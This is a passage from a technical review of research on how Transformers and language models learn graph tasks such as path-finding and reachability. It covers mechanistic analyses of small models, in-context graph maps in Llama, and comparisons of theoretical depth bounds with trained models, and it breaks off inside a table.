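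In another experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on harder tests. They gave failures a reward of −1, so the model could improve by moving away from wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' theory of graph tasks leaves out this way of learning. In their version of policy gradient, failures get a reward of zero and drop out of the loss, so these problems would have had no effect.

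*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise finds that hard problems do the most to expand what a model can solve, but says the wider question is still debated. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a review, attributes many of the conflicting results to how well the base model already suits the task.

The theory from the graph task agrees best with experiments on combining skills. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained models on invented biographies, with questions that required both a memorised fact and a new one from the prompt. Models fine-tuned directly on the combined task answered 90 per cent of questions correctly when the facts and reasoning paths were familiar, but only 18 per cent when they were new. Reinforcement learning closed much of this gap, but only if the model had already mastered each skill separately. Similarly, the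 small model can discover the route from 1 to 4 only if it already knows the edges.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that a model reliably learns to combine skills by practising the combinations, but not by practising each skill alone. This fits the graph example, where practising the edges one at a time would never show the model that node 2 is on the way to node 4.

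### Similar results from different changes

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained with reinforcement learning are better at questions that chain several memorised facts, and that their advantage grows with the number of levels they have to go through. It also reports that much of the improvement came from training on the model's own recent answers, as Wang and colleagues' account of exploration would predict.

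But reinforcement learning appears to change the models differently inside. It improved the stored graph itself in the small Transformer, whereas in the language models it mainly changed how they processed the questions and left their representations of facts largely intact. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic, finding that training changed the probabilities of the model's outputs but not how it represented errors internally. A one-layer Transformer has little room for such a distinction, because the same scores store its graph and choose its next step.

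## Which algorithms models learn for graph tasks

Several groups have tried to work out the steps that small Transformers follow on graph tasks, because a correct path doesn't show how the model found it. They have arrived at a different algorithm almost every time.

### Climbing a tree from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer model on binary trees with 16 nodes. The prompt lists the edges, then a goal at the end of a branch, then the root. The model must write the path from the root to the goal, and it got the whole path right on 99.7 per cent of new trees.

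They found that the model mainly uses backward chaining, which means that it starts at the goal and climbs one level per layer. This works because every node in a tree except the root has exactly one parent. Here is a smaller tree, with the parent first in each edge:

`1 7 , 1 2 , 5 1 , 5 6 , 3 8 , 3 5   goal 7   root 3`

The path is 3, 5, 1, 7, so the model first has to choose 5 over 8. In the first layer, the second node of each edge picks up the first, so the 7 in `1 7` now carries a record of 1. The last position in the prompt picks up the goal. In each later layer, the last position attends to the edge that ends in the node it has just reached, and copies that edge's parent:

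| Layer | Edge found | Node added at the last position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 7 (the goal) |
| 2 | `1 7` | 1 |
| 3 | `5 1` | 5 |
| 4 | `3 5` | 3 |

The chain has now reached the current node, 3, so the next step is 5, the node just before 3 in the chain. After writing 5, the model repeats the process and gets 1.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with causal scrubbing, a strict form of activation patching. If the head in layer 3 only adds the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable with its output on any other tree that has the same node in that position (node 5 in the example). When they made swaps like this, the model kept nearly all its performance on paths of up to five edges.

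The small model can climb at most five edges this way because the first of its six layers only joins the ends of edges. For longer paths, it also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial chains at commas and other positions whose own content it doesn't need, then joins them to the main chain. Replacing the stored chains with chains from other trees hurt performance on long paths but not on short ones. As a third method and last resort, the final two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own, since a childless node is usually a wrong guess when the goal is far away.

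The researchers analysed only prompts that list the deepest edges first, and they used separate tokens for each node as a parent and as a child, which probably makes the right edge easier to find. The depth limit applies only when the model must answer without writing out steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of task with a one-layer Transformer that writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it, using written tokens in place of extra layers.

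### Shortest paths from distances between edges

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer Transformers to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of up to 10 nodes. Nodes in these graphs have no unique parent, and two layers allow only one step of climbing from a node to its parent. The model still got 99.42 per cent right on new graphs.

The researchers think the first layer gives each edge a vector that reflects its place in the graph, so that nearby edges have similar vectors. The second layer then compares the edges at the current node with those at the target, and the model takes the edge whose vector is closest to that of an edge at the target.

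They measure closeness with the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an end. If $A$ is the line graph's adjacency matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of neighbours of each node, its normalised Laplacian is

$$\bar L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}.$$

The eigenvectors of $\bar L$ with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues change gradually across the graph. Their entries can therefore serve as coordinates that place neighbouring edges close together, known as a spectral embedding. Suppose the original graph has the edges 1–2, 2–5, 2–3 and 3–4. The first of these eigenvectors gives the coordinates:

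| Edge | 1–2 | 2–5 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.44 | 0.44 | −0.29 | −0.73 |

To get from node 2 to node 4, the algorithm compares the three edges at node 2 with 3–4, the only edge at node 4. Edge 2–3 is the closest to 3–4, so the algorithm moves to node 3.

In a model with four attention heads, distances between the edge vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances in this embedding. Attention maps showed one head that picked out edges at the current node and another that picked out edges at the target. When the researchers ran the algorithm without a neural network, it solved 99.32 per cent of the test problems. They also predicted that a model would need vectors longer than the largest possible number of edges, which is 45 for a graph with 10 nodes. Vectors of length 64 were enough, but vectors of length 32 were enough only for graphs with at most 25 edges.

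The proposal is ingenious, but the evidence for it is weaker than for backward chaining. Two different algorithms can both be right 99 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues found that one coordinate was enough for about 80 per cent of the graphs and used more for the others, a flexibility that the model may not have. A narrow model might also fail with any method that has to distinguish 45 edges.

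The correlation could also have a simpler cause. Suppose the first layer only adds together the vectors of an edge's two nodes, and those vectors have length one and are at right angles. The dot product of two different edges is then 1 if they share a node and 0 if they don't, so the table of dot products is $2I + A$, where $A$ is the line graph's adjacency matrix. The main directions in which the edge vectors vary would then roughly match the spectral embedding, even if the model hadn't computed any distances beyond immediate neighbours. To rule this out, researchers could move one edge's vector and see whether the model changes its route as the algorithm predicts.

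### Building up shapes and joining edges

Dai, Yang and colleagues studied small Transformers that list the nodes of a given shape in a graph. They propose that these models assemble the shape layer by layer, a process they call induced substructure filtration. They took the vector at the last token of each graph's description and plotted it with t-SNE, a method that maps long vectors to points in two dimensions while trying to keep similar ones together. In one experiment, the model had to find a square. At layer 2, graphs with the answer 2431 lay near graphs with the answers 0431 and 2413. At layer 3, they had moved closer to those with the answer 0431, which has the same last three nodes. By the last layer, each answer formed its own cluster.

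Accuracy at different depths fits this idea. With 300,000 training graphs, accuracy on squares rose from 72 per cent with three layers to 94 per cent with four. The researchers suggest that a shape needs about as many layers as it has nodes, but this is approximate, since four layers gave 86 per cent on pentagons. Models also did better when they first wrote out the parts of a complicated shape. For a square with a diagonal, this raised a three-layer model's accuracy from 20 to 66 per cent.

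They prove that a Transformer can build up shapes like this, but their construction needs vectors whose length grows in proportion to $n^k$, for a shape of $k$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes. For a square in a 16-node graph, $n^k$ is 65,536, while the trained models used vectors of length 384. The trained models must therefore use a method that works with much shorter vectors, and the plots don't show what that method is.

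In one experiment on the prompts, researchers trained a model to accept either a shape's name or a description such as `A:BC,B:C` for a triangle. Replacing that description with its punctuation alone, `:,:`, reduced accuracy on triangles only from 98 to 92 per cent. The model was using the description as a label and mostly ignoring the structure it described.

Dai, Lo and colleagues used circuit tracing to look for what path-finding and shape-finding have in common. When one of their five-layer models was about to write the 5 in the path 4, 5, 7, it combined the tokens of the edges 4→5 and 5→7. They call this token merging and found it in all three of their tasks. In path-finding, token merging moved from the first two layers to the third as the graphs became denser.

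Their models memorise parts of the larger graph behind the prompts, and could also name a node's neighbours when given only that node. In models with vectors of length 192, the input embedding alone stored the identities of all of a node's neighbours, while models with vectors half as long spread this information over several layers.

Token merging is probably better understood as a component of an algorithm than as a complete one. A model can't follow the edge 4→5 until some position holds both 4 and 5, and Brinkmann and colleagues' model also joins each edge's two nodes in its first layer.

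### Why the algorithms differ

The table adds the path-merging that Saparov and colleagues found on graphs requiring a deep search:

| Study | Task | Model | Proposed algorithm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Path from the root of a tree | 6 layers, 1.2 million parameters | Climb from the goal, one edge per layer | Swapped activations between runs |
| Saparov and colleagues | Next step in a directed graph | 6 layers, attention in both directions | Merge sets of reachable nodes | Changed attention weights and inputs |
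| Cohen and colleagues | Shortest path in an undirected graph | 2 layers, vectors of length 512 | Compare distances between edges | Correlations and attention maps |
| Dai, Yang and colleagues | Nodes of a given shape | 2 to 5 layers, vectors of length 384 | Build up the shape layer by layer | t-SNE plots and accuracy by depth |
| Dai, Lo and colleagues | Paths and shapes | 5 layers, vectors of length 96 | Join the tokens of relevant edges | Circuit tracing |

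Only the first two accounts are based on interventions inside the model. Because the others are based on descriptions of its activations, they are more likely to change when someone tests them.

The studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell what caused each difference in the algorithms their models learned, though some causes are easy to guess. A model can climb a tree from child to parent without making any choices, but it can't do this in a graph with loops. A two-layer model can't climb far in either case. Bidirectional attention lets every node collect information from the whole prompt.

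The researchers also used different tools, which may have influenced what they found. Plots of similar vectors tend to suggest a geometric algorithm, and swapping activations is suited to finding an algorithm with separate steps. Someone who applied causal scrubbing to Cohen and colleagues' model might describe it quite differently. It would help to train one architecture separately on trees and on undirected graphs, then analyse both models with the same tools.

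These results make it doubtful that Transformers use a single mechanism for graph tasks. If the algorithm depends on whether edges run one way or both ways, there is little reason to expect a language model trained on human writing to use the same one. Smaller components seem more likely to appear in language models. Joining the two ends of an edge and matching the current node against earlier tokens each occur in several of these models, and both operations are useful for ordinary text.

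### Looking for the same algorithms in language models

Brinkmann and colleagues say it remains unclear whether large language models use backward chaining. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen models make near-miss errors that fit backward chaining, but the similarity is only in behaviour. Cohen and colleagues' evidence for the spectral method comes only from their small models.

To check their account in a language model, Dai, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 triangle problems, after which it solved 59 per cent of the test problems. As in the small models, graphs with the same answer formed clearer clusters in deeper layers. For example, graphs with the answers 302 and 304 were easier to tell apart at layer 23 than at layer 17. Separation fell slightly in the last layers, perhaps because Llama often begins its responses with an explanation. About 23 per cent of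 its responses included Python code.

They also fine-tuned three language models to find squares. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score rose from 0.4 to 66 per cent. However, the training and test problems had only four different answers in total, so a model could score about 25 per cent by guessing.

The clustering carried over from the small models, but it is little evidence of which algorithm the model uses. Any model that gives different answers must have different vectors by the final layer, whatever its algorithm. Filtration specifically predicts that the model finds part of the triangle first and uses it to find the rest. Researchers could test this by replacing the vector in a middle layer with one from a graph whose triangle shares two of the three nodes, and checking whether only the third node of the answer changes.

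### Maps of a graph inside Llama

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave language models a graph task without fine-tuning them. They arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. The prompt was a random walk on this grid, so each word was a neighbour of the one before it. The model had to continue the walk with a valid neighbour, and Llama-3.1-8B got better at this as the walk got longer.

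The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each word at a late layer and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot looked like the grid. Rings and hexagonal grids also appeared when the walks followed those shapes. When they used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the usual weekly circle still dominated, but the new ring appeared in the third and fourth directions.

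To measure how well the vectors matched the graph, they used the Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\, \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this allows it to do the task. In a preliminary intervention, they also found that changing the vectors along the plotted directions affected accuracy.

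Andy Arditi gives a simpler explanation in ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026). If "bird" has followed "apple" once, it must be a neighbour of "apple", so a model can continue correctly by copying whatever followed the current word before. Induction heads do exactly this, with the help of previous-token heads, which record at each position what came just before it. Arditi switched off different sets of Llama's 1,024 heads:

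| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Without the 32 induction heads, accuracy fell by more than half, but the plot still looked like a grid, so a good map is not enough for the model to do the task. Without the previous-token heads, the plot no longer looked like a grid.

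Arditi thinks the map is a by-product of these previous-token heads. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so mixing it into the current word's vector makes neighbours more alike. To show that this could be enough, Arditi gave each word a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j.$$

Here $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The original vectors formed a shapeless cloud, but the new ones formed a clear grid. This doesn't explain why Llama's map takes so long to appear, since its previous-token heads are active from the start. Real attention heads also transform what they copy instead of simply adding it.

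Results from other language models suggest that the maps have little use. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced them in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. These models continued a walk well when it came directly before the next word, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in a reply, although the map was just as good. Copying would also fail in a reply, because the last token before it is a formatting marker with no earlier neighbours to copy.

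In a second test, the models saw a walk and then several examples of a rule such as "move two squares down", and had to apply the rule to another word. The best accuracy was about 40 per cent, on the four-by-four grid. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates, some models scored more than 75 per cent, so the rule itself was not too hard. Reasoning models from leading companies solved some of these problems by working through them in writing, but were still unreliable.

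Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, defend part of the original interpretation. When they mixed walks on a grid and on a ring in one prompt, both shapes appeared in Llama's vectors, in separate directions. They argue that copying alone would have produced a single blurred shape. They also inserted the vector from the last position of a grid prompt into a ring prompt that ended with the same word. In late layers, this made Llama favour the word's neighbours on the grid, including ones that had never followed it in the ring prompt. They conclude that Llama uses both copying and a representation of the whole graph.

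The result from late layers doesn't need a representation of the whole graph. By that point, the vector from the grid prompt may already contain neighbours that induction heads copied from the grid walk, and the patch would bring them along. Steering gives better evidence. Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference between grid and ring vectors and added a multiple of it during new ring prompts. This moved Llama's preference about 45 per cent of the way to the grid, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But steering had much more trouble with connections that the ring prompt hadn't shown. Their measure of energy also went from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring walk grew longer, although a better map should lower it. (The margin of error was 0.076, so it may not have changed at all.)

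A cleaner test would leave one edge of the grid out of the walk, since a model that had worked out the grid might still predict that edge, which copying could never do. Other researchers still use the task. Jack Ransome's *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* replicates the map and tries to reconcile the two explanations. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the task to compare architectures with up to 3 billion parameters, and takes copying into account when interpreting the results.

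Induction heads currently have the best causal support as an explanation of how Llama continues these walks. But researchers first found these heads in a model trained on ordinary text, so they aren't an example of a circuit that carried over from a graph task.

### Graphs stored as geometry

Maps also appear when a model memorises a graph in its weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues distinguish two ways of storing one. If $\Phi(u)$ is the vector for node $u$, the score for an edge between $u$ and $v$ could be

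$$\underbrace{\Phi(u)^\top W\, \Phi(v)}_{\text{associative}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{\Phi(u)^\top \Phi(v)}_{\text{geometric}}.$$

In associative memory, the node vectors are arbitrary and the matrix $W$ stores the edges as a lookup table. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves encode the graph, because connected nodes end up close together.

Suppose a star graph has the branches 0–1–2–3 and 0–4–5–6. A model that learns the edges geometrically places 1 near 2 and 2 near 3, so 1 and 3 end up close together even though they never appear in the same training example. To find the first step from 0 to 3, the model only needs to check whether 1 or 4 is closer to 3. With a look-up table, it would have to go from 3 to 2 and then from 2 to 1, and models rarely learn such chains when they are trained only on the final answer.

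This could explain how the star-graph models found the first step on branches whose full paths they had never seen. In the trained models, the tip of a branch was closer to the first node of its own branch than to the first nodes of others. The same was true of a model trained only on single edges, which also did well on unseen branches after further training on first steps. When the node vectors were frozen at their starting values, models could still memorise the edges of tiny graphs but failed to learn the path-finding task. This suggests that the geometry matters for finding paths, although the experiment changed how models were trained and did not intervene in a finished model.

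It also helps explain the contrast with *ALPINE*, whose simplified Transformer stores edges and observed connections in tables of separate scores, a method close to associative memory.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues find it puzzling that models learn a geometric memory instead of a look-up table. On tiny graphs, a model could learn the table in two updates, while the geometry took about 100. The geometry also did not depend on path-finding examples, a shortage of parameters or the usual penalties on large weights. In a simpler two-layer network, they trace it to training, which tends to favour the graph's leading eigenvectors. These are the same kind of coordinates that Cohen and colleagues and Park and colleagues describe. Anything that makes neighbours' vectors more alike tends to produce such coordinates, as Arditi's random vectors show. Finding them is therefore weak evidence about what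 a model does with them, and the three cases may not share an algorithm.

The evidence that geometric memory supports reasoning without written steps comes only from symbolic tasks, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) extends the theory to factual recall and includes experiments on pretrained language models, which it describes as preliminary. It suggests that the geometry in real models might appear in the middle layers rather than in the input vectors, particularly for names that take up several tokens. The use of this geometry to find paths has therefore been shown only in small models.

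Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a language model on invented places, with each link in a separate document, and checking whether the vectors for places several links apart become close. They could then move one place's vector towards another branch and see whether the model's answers about that place change to match. Ordinary facts would make a poor test because plenty of text mentions Paris and Europe together, so finding their vectors close wouldn't show that the model had combined "Paris is in France" with "France is in Europe".

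## Whether proofs about graph tasks predict trained models

Some researchers analyze small trained Transformers to find the algorithms they learned. Theorists instead use the architecture to prove what a Transformer of a given size can or can't compute. Many of their proofs concern reachability, because it is a simple task in which the number of layers clearly matters.

### Doubling the distance

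A model that follows one edge per layer needs eight layers for a path of eight edges. It can manage with far fewer if every node keeps a record of the nodes it can reach and all the nodes combine their records at the same time. Take the path 0→1→2→3→4→5→6→7→8. At first, each node's record contains only the next node. In each round, every node looks up the nodes in its record and adds the contents of their records to its own:

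| Round | Distance covered | What node 0 adds | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 edge | 1 | The edge list |
| 1 | 2 edges | 2 | Node 1's record |
| 2 | 4 edges | 3 and 4 | Node 2's record |
| 3 | 8 edges | 5, 6, 7 and 8 | Node 4's record |

The distance doubles because the other nodes make progress too. By the time node 0 has a record of node 4, node 4 already has a record of node 8. If $B_\ell(i,j)$ means that a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from $i$ to $j$, each round computes

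$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a node } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

A path of $D$ edges therefore takes about $\log_2 D$ rounds, or about 10 rounds for a thousand edges and 20 for a million. Saparov and colleagues found an imperfect version of this path-merging in their small models.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a Transformer can carry out the doubling on any graph. Their construction uses 17 layers to prepare, two for each doubling and one to read off the answer, so a graph of $n$ nodes needs $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers. They calculate that 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, are enough for 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for 2.1 billion.

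These figures depend on generous assumptions. The prompt must contain $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, one for every combination of $i$, $k$ and $j$. That is about two million tokens for 128 nodes and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion nodes. The proof also assumes that attention divides its weight exactly evenly among the best matches and ignores everything else. So the proof shows that 32 layers are deep enough in principle, but not that any existing 32-layer model could handle 128 nodes.

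If standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, a Transformer with a fixed number of layers can't solve reachability on graphs of every size, even if it writes out a number of steps proportional to $\log n$. Making the number of layers grow in proportion to $\log n$ removes this limit.

### How much depth and width each task needs

Proofs of this kind are also the basis for Sanford and colleagues' division of graph tasks into retrieval, parallelizable and search tasks. Sanford and colleagues compare a Transformer to a network of computers that each have little memory and exchange limited amounts of data in rounds, with each round corresponding roughly to a layer. If $N$ is the number of nodes and edges together, and $\epsilon$ is any small positive number, the following sizes are enough:

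| Class | Example | Layers | Length of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Edge existence | 1 | $O(\log N)$ |
| Parallelizable | Connectivity, with edges running both ways | $O(\log N)$ | $O(N^{\epsilon})$ |
| Search | Reachability in a directed graph | $O(\log N)$ | $O(N^{1/2+\epsilon})$ |

They also prove that a model with such short vectors needs at least on the order of $\log N$ layers for parallelizable tasks, if a conjecture about parallel computers is true. According to *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), the reason for the conjecture is that every known method for such computers seems to need about $\log n$ rounds to find connections in graphs with few edges.

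Sanford and colleagues assume that the feed-forward part of a layer can compute any function of a position's vector. This makes their impossibility results stronger, because even such a powerful model would fail, but weakens their positive results, because a real model may not be able to compute the function it needs. They also warn that a model won't necessarily learn a solution just because it can express one.

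*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, by Ma and Sojoudi, studies models that write out a depth-first search. They measure a layer's size by multiplying its number of attention heads, vector length and bits of precision. This size is how much information the layer can deliver to one position, and it does not measure the number of parameters or the running time. One layer needs a size of order $N^2$, where $N$ is now the number of nodes alone, while two layers need only about $N\log N$.

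The reason is that the two ends of an edge are separate tokens. With one layer, the last position has to gather enough information about all the edges to match up their ends itself, and a dense graph has about $N^2$ edges. With two layers, the first can join the ends of each edge, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' model, so the second only has to look up the edges that leave the current node.

In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the second layer has one head for moving forward and one for backtracking. Suppose the graph is `1 2 | 2 3 | 3 1 | 2 4`, the goal is 4, and the model has written 1, 2, 3. The only edge from 3 leads to 1, which the forward head cancels because the search has already visited it. The backtracking head gives node 2, where the search came from, a lower score than a forward move would get, but 2 is now the best option, so the model returns to it. The forward head then cancels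 3 and gives 4 a high score, so the model moves to 4.

With more layers, the model can check whether a branch leads to the goal before entering it. A model with $k \geq 3$ layers can look ahead $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 2, 3, 5 and 9 steps for three, four, five and six layers. At the start of the eight-edge path, it would need six layers to detect that node 1 leads to node 8. It detects only whether the goal is within range, so it won't necessarily take the shortest route.

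Ma and Sojoudi prove all their theorems in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real training. By their formula, a 16-layer model could look 8,193 steps ahead, but Xu and colleagues' small Transformer, trained on star graphs of a single depth, couldn't look more than three steps ahead even with 16 or 32 layers.

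The paper also contains a theorem about learning, with much narrower conditions. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and part of the second in advance, and train only the matrices that decide where the second layer attends. Their training data is one carefully chosen graph with its nodes renamed in every possible way. Because of this symmetry, and symmetrical starting weights, training amounts to adjusting eight numbers. The trained model generalizes well. In tests with 16 nodes, it eventually chose a valid move in all 64,325 situations taken from 300 random graphs. But Saparov and colleagues trained whole Transformers on depth-first search and found that learning got harder as the graphs grew, which the theorem does not predict.

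### A limit that trained models obey

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, made a prediction that held up much better. They give the model one vector per node, listing that node's neighbours, and ask which pairs of nodes are connected. In a simplified Transformer, each layer can triple the distance covered. In the first layer, two nodes that are two edges apart share a neighbour, so one can attend to the other and copy its list, which extends one edge further. After $L$ layers, the lists cover $3^L$ edges, so two layers would be enough for the eight-edge path.

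They also prove that, if no weights are negative, no model of this kind can be right on all graphs with longer distances. They didn't impose this restriction in training, but the trained models still had the predicted limits. Two-layer models were at least 99 per cent accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 apart. Both became unreliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer Transformer also had a limit of 9.

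But a trained model could still fail on graphs within the limit. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer Transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes, and it labelled every pair correctly in almost all new graphs of the same kind. They then tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes. No two nodes in a chain are more than 9 edges apart, but the model got almost none of these graphs completely right, and adding layers didn't help.

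They explain this by dividing the model's weights into two parts. One part follows edges, as in the tripling argument. The other ignores the structure of the graph and predicts that two nodes are connected if both have many edges, a shortcut that often works on random graphs. If the training data contains connected nodes that are too far apart for the model to link by following edges, only the shortcut can reduce the loss on those nodes. Training on nodes that aren't connected weakens the shortcut, since it wrongly links them. Which method the model learns depends on the balance between these cases.

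The remedy is to remove training graphs with distances beyond the model's limit. An ordinary two-layer Transformer trained on the remaining graphs succeeded on the separate chains. Removing too many graphs also caused problems, as one-layer models, whose limit is 3, failed to generalize if no training graph had a distance above 2. Saparov and colleagues succeeded with a mixture of difficulties, which fits this account because their hardest graphs needed 20 steps and six layers could cover 64 if each doubled the distance covered.

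### When the right solution exists but models don't find it

Depth matters less if a model can store useful information about each node in advance. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer models on one fixed graph that never appeared in the prompt. Each training example gave two nodes and whether a path led from the first to the second, and the models had to predict the answer for other pairs.

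Trained models did well on grids where every edge runs in the direction of increasing coordinates. On such a grid, one node can reach another exactly when none of the second node's coordinates is smaller than the first's. A model that has learned the coordinates can compare them without following a path. Models did worse on grids with more dimensions, and they did poorly on graphs made of many separate chains. Larger models did better on grids, but size helped less on chains.

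Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because they don't fit as easily into a space with few dimensions. They use the chains A→B→C and D→E→F as an example, and show that no arrangement on a single line works. But two dimensions are enough:

| Node | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Second coordinate | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

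Both coordinates increase along each chain, while moving from one chain to the other always lowers one of them. The same method works for any number of chains. So a simple solution exists, but the models had trouble finding it.

Separate chains may be harder partly because they provide fewer examples of connected nodes. With 100 nodes, ten chains contain 450 connected pairs, while a ten-by-ten grid contains 2,925. This would also explain why models did better when Roy and Saparov lengthened the chains without adding more. Whatever the cause, a proof that a small set of coordinates can represent the graph wouldn't have predicted the difficulty.

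### Seven theories and 19 tasks

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven general theories of what Transformers can do. For each of 19 tasks, the paper works out whether each theory implies that the task is easy or hard, proving new results where the literature had gaps. The tasks include finding the symbol at a given position, deciding whether at least half the bits in a string are 1s (majority), deciding whether the number of 1s is odd (parity), matching brackets and adding binary numbers. The three graph tasks are edge existence, directed reachability and undirected reachability.

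They then ran three experiments. In the first, they trained four-layer Transformers from scratch and tested them on new problems of the same size, up to 256 symbols or nodes. In the second, they trained models on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256, using 27 combinations of model size and method for encoding positions. In the third, they gave the tasks to five language models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three solved examples and reasoning switched off. They counted a task as easy if a model scored at least 90 per cent at the largest size, on a scale where guessing usually scores 0.

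The table shows how many of each theory's predictions were right:

| Theory | Main idea | Same size | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Each attention head selects one position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | A Transformer is like a shallow circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The circuit also has gates that can count | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
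| C-RASP | Information moves only by counting over earlier positions | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Computers exchange limited messages in a few rounds | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | Little information can pass from earlier text to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if changing single bits often changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |

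No theory fitted all the results. C-RASP came closest, but it implies that Transformers can't do what induction heads do, which is copy whatever followed a symbol the last time it appeared. The small models learned to do this, and some could still do it on much longer inputs.

Predictions that a task is hard were more reliable than predictions that it is easy. For small models tested on graphs of the same size as those they were trained on, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Altabaa and colleagues explain that an "easy" prediction often comes from a hand-built solution that training may never find. Some theories only set an upper limit on what Transformers can do, so "easy" means only that the theory doesn't rule the task out.

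A theory can correctly predict that a task is hard but give the wrong reason. Several theories imply that no Transformer of fixed size can compute parity for strings of every length. But the small models failed even on eight-bit strings, of which there are only 256. With 65,536 training examples, their accuracy on the training data was between 50 and 59 per cent. The models could easily have represented a table of 256 answers, so the failure must have come from training.

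Reachability is similar. All six theories that cover it predict that it is hard, though some rely on unproved conjectures. The small models did fail, but on graphs with only eight nodes, where no path needs more than seven edges. The arguments behind the predictions apply to graphs of unlimited size, so they can't explain why a four-layer model fails on such small ones.

The models also failed at edge existence, although it needs only one look-up and Sanford and colleagues prove that a single layer can do it. Altabaa and colleagues then gave the models more guidance by labelling every edge in the list according to whether it was the one in the question. They also put the question before the edge list, so that the models could compare each edge with the question as they processed the list. The models then solved the task at every size except 128 nodes, where the best run scored 87 per cent.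 Because the researchers made both changes together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the labels.

The language models had different strengths from the small models. They solved edge existence without reasoning, but failed at majority and at finding the symbol in a given position, both of which the small models learned. Like the small models, they failed at reachability as the graphs grew. Every theory predicted the language models' results less accurately than a rule that calls every task hard, which would have been right on 15 of the 17 tasks.

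With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks, including both kinds of reachability, at sizes up to 128. The exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one version of the look-up task, and the unusual answer format probably caused the failures on brackets. The theories cover only a single forward pass, so these results don't contradict them, but we can infer little from them about what a language model can do when it writes out its reasoning. GPT-5 was no longer among the strongest models when the paper appeared, so newer models may do better even without reasoning.

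### Why other small models learned reachability

Altabaa and colleagues' failure with eight nodes looks odd beside the successes of other groups. These studies differ in what the model receives and what it has to predict:

| Study | Form of the graph | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altabaa and colleagues | Edge list | One yes or no per question, up to 65,536 examples | Failed with 8 nodes |
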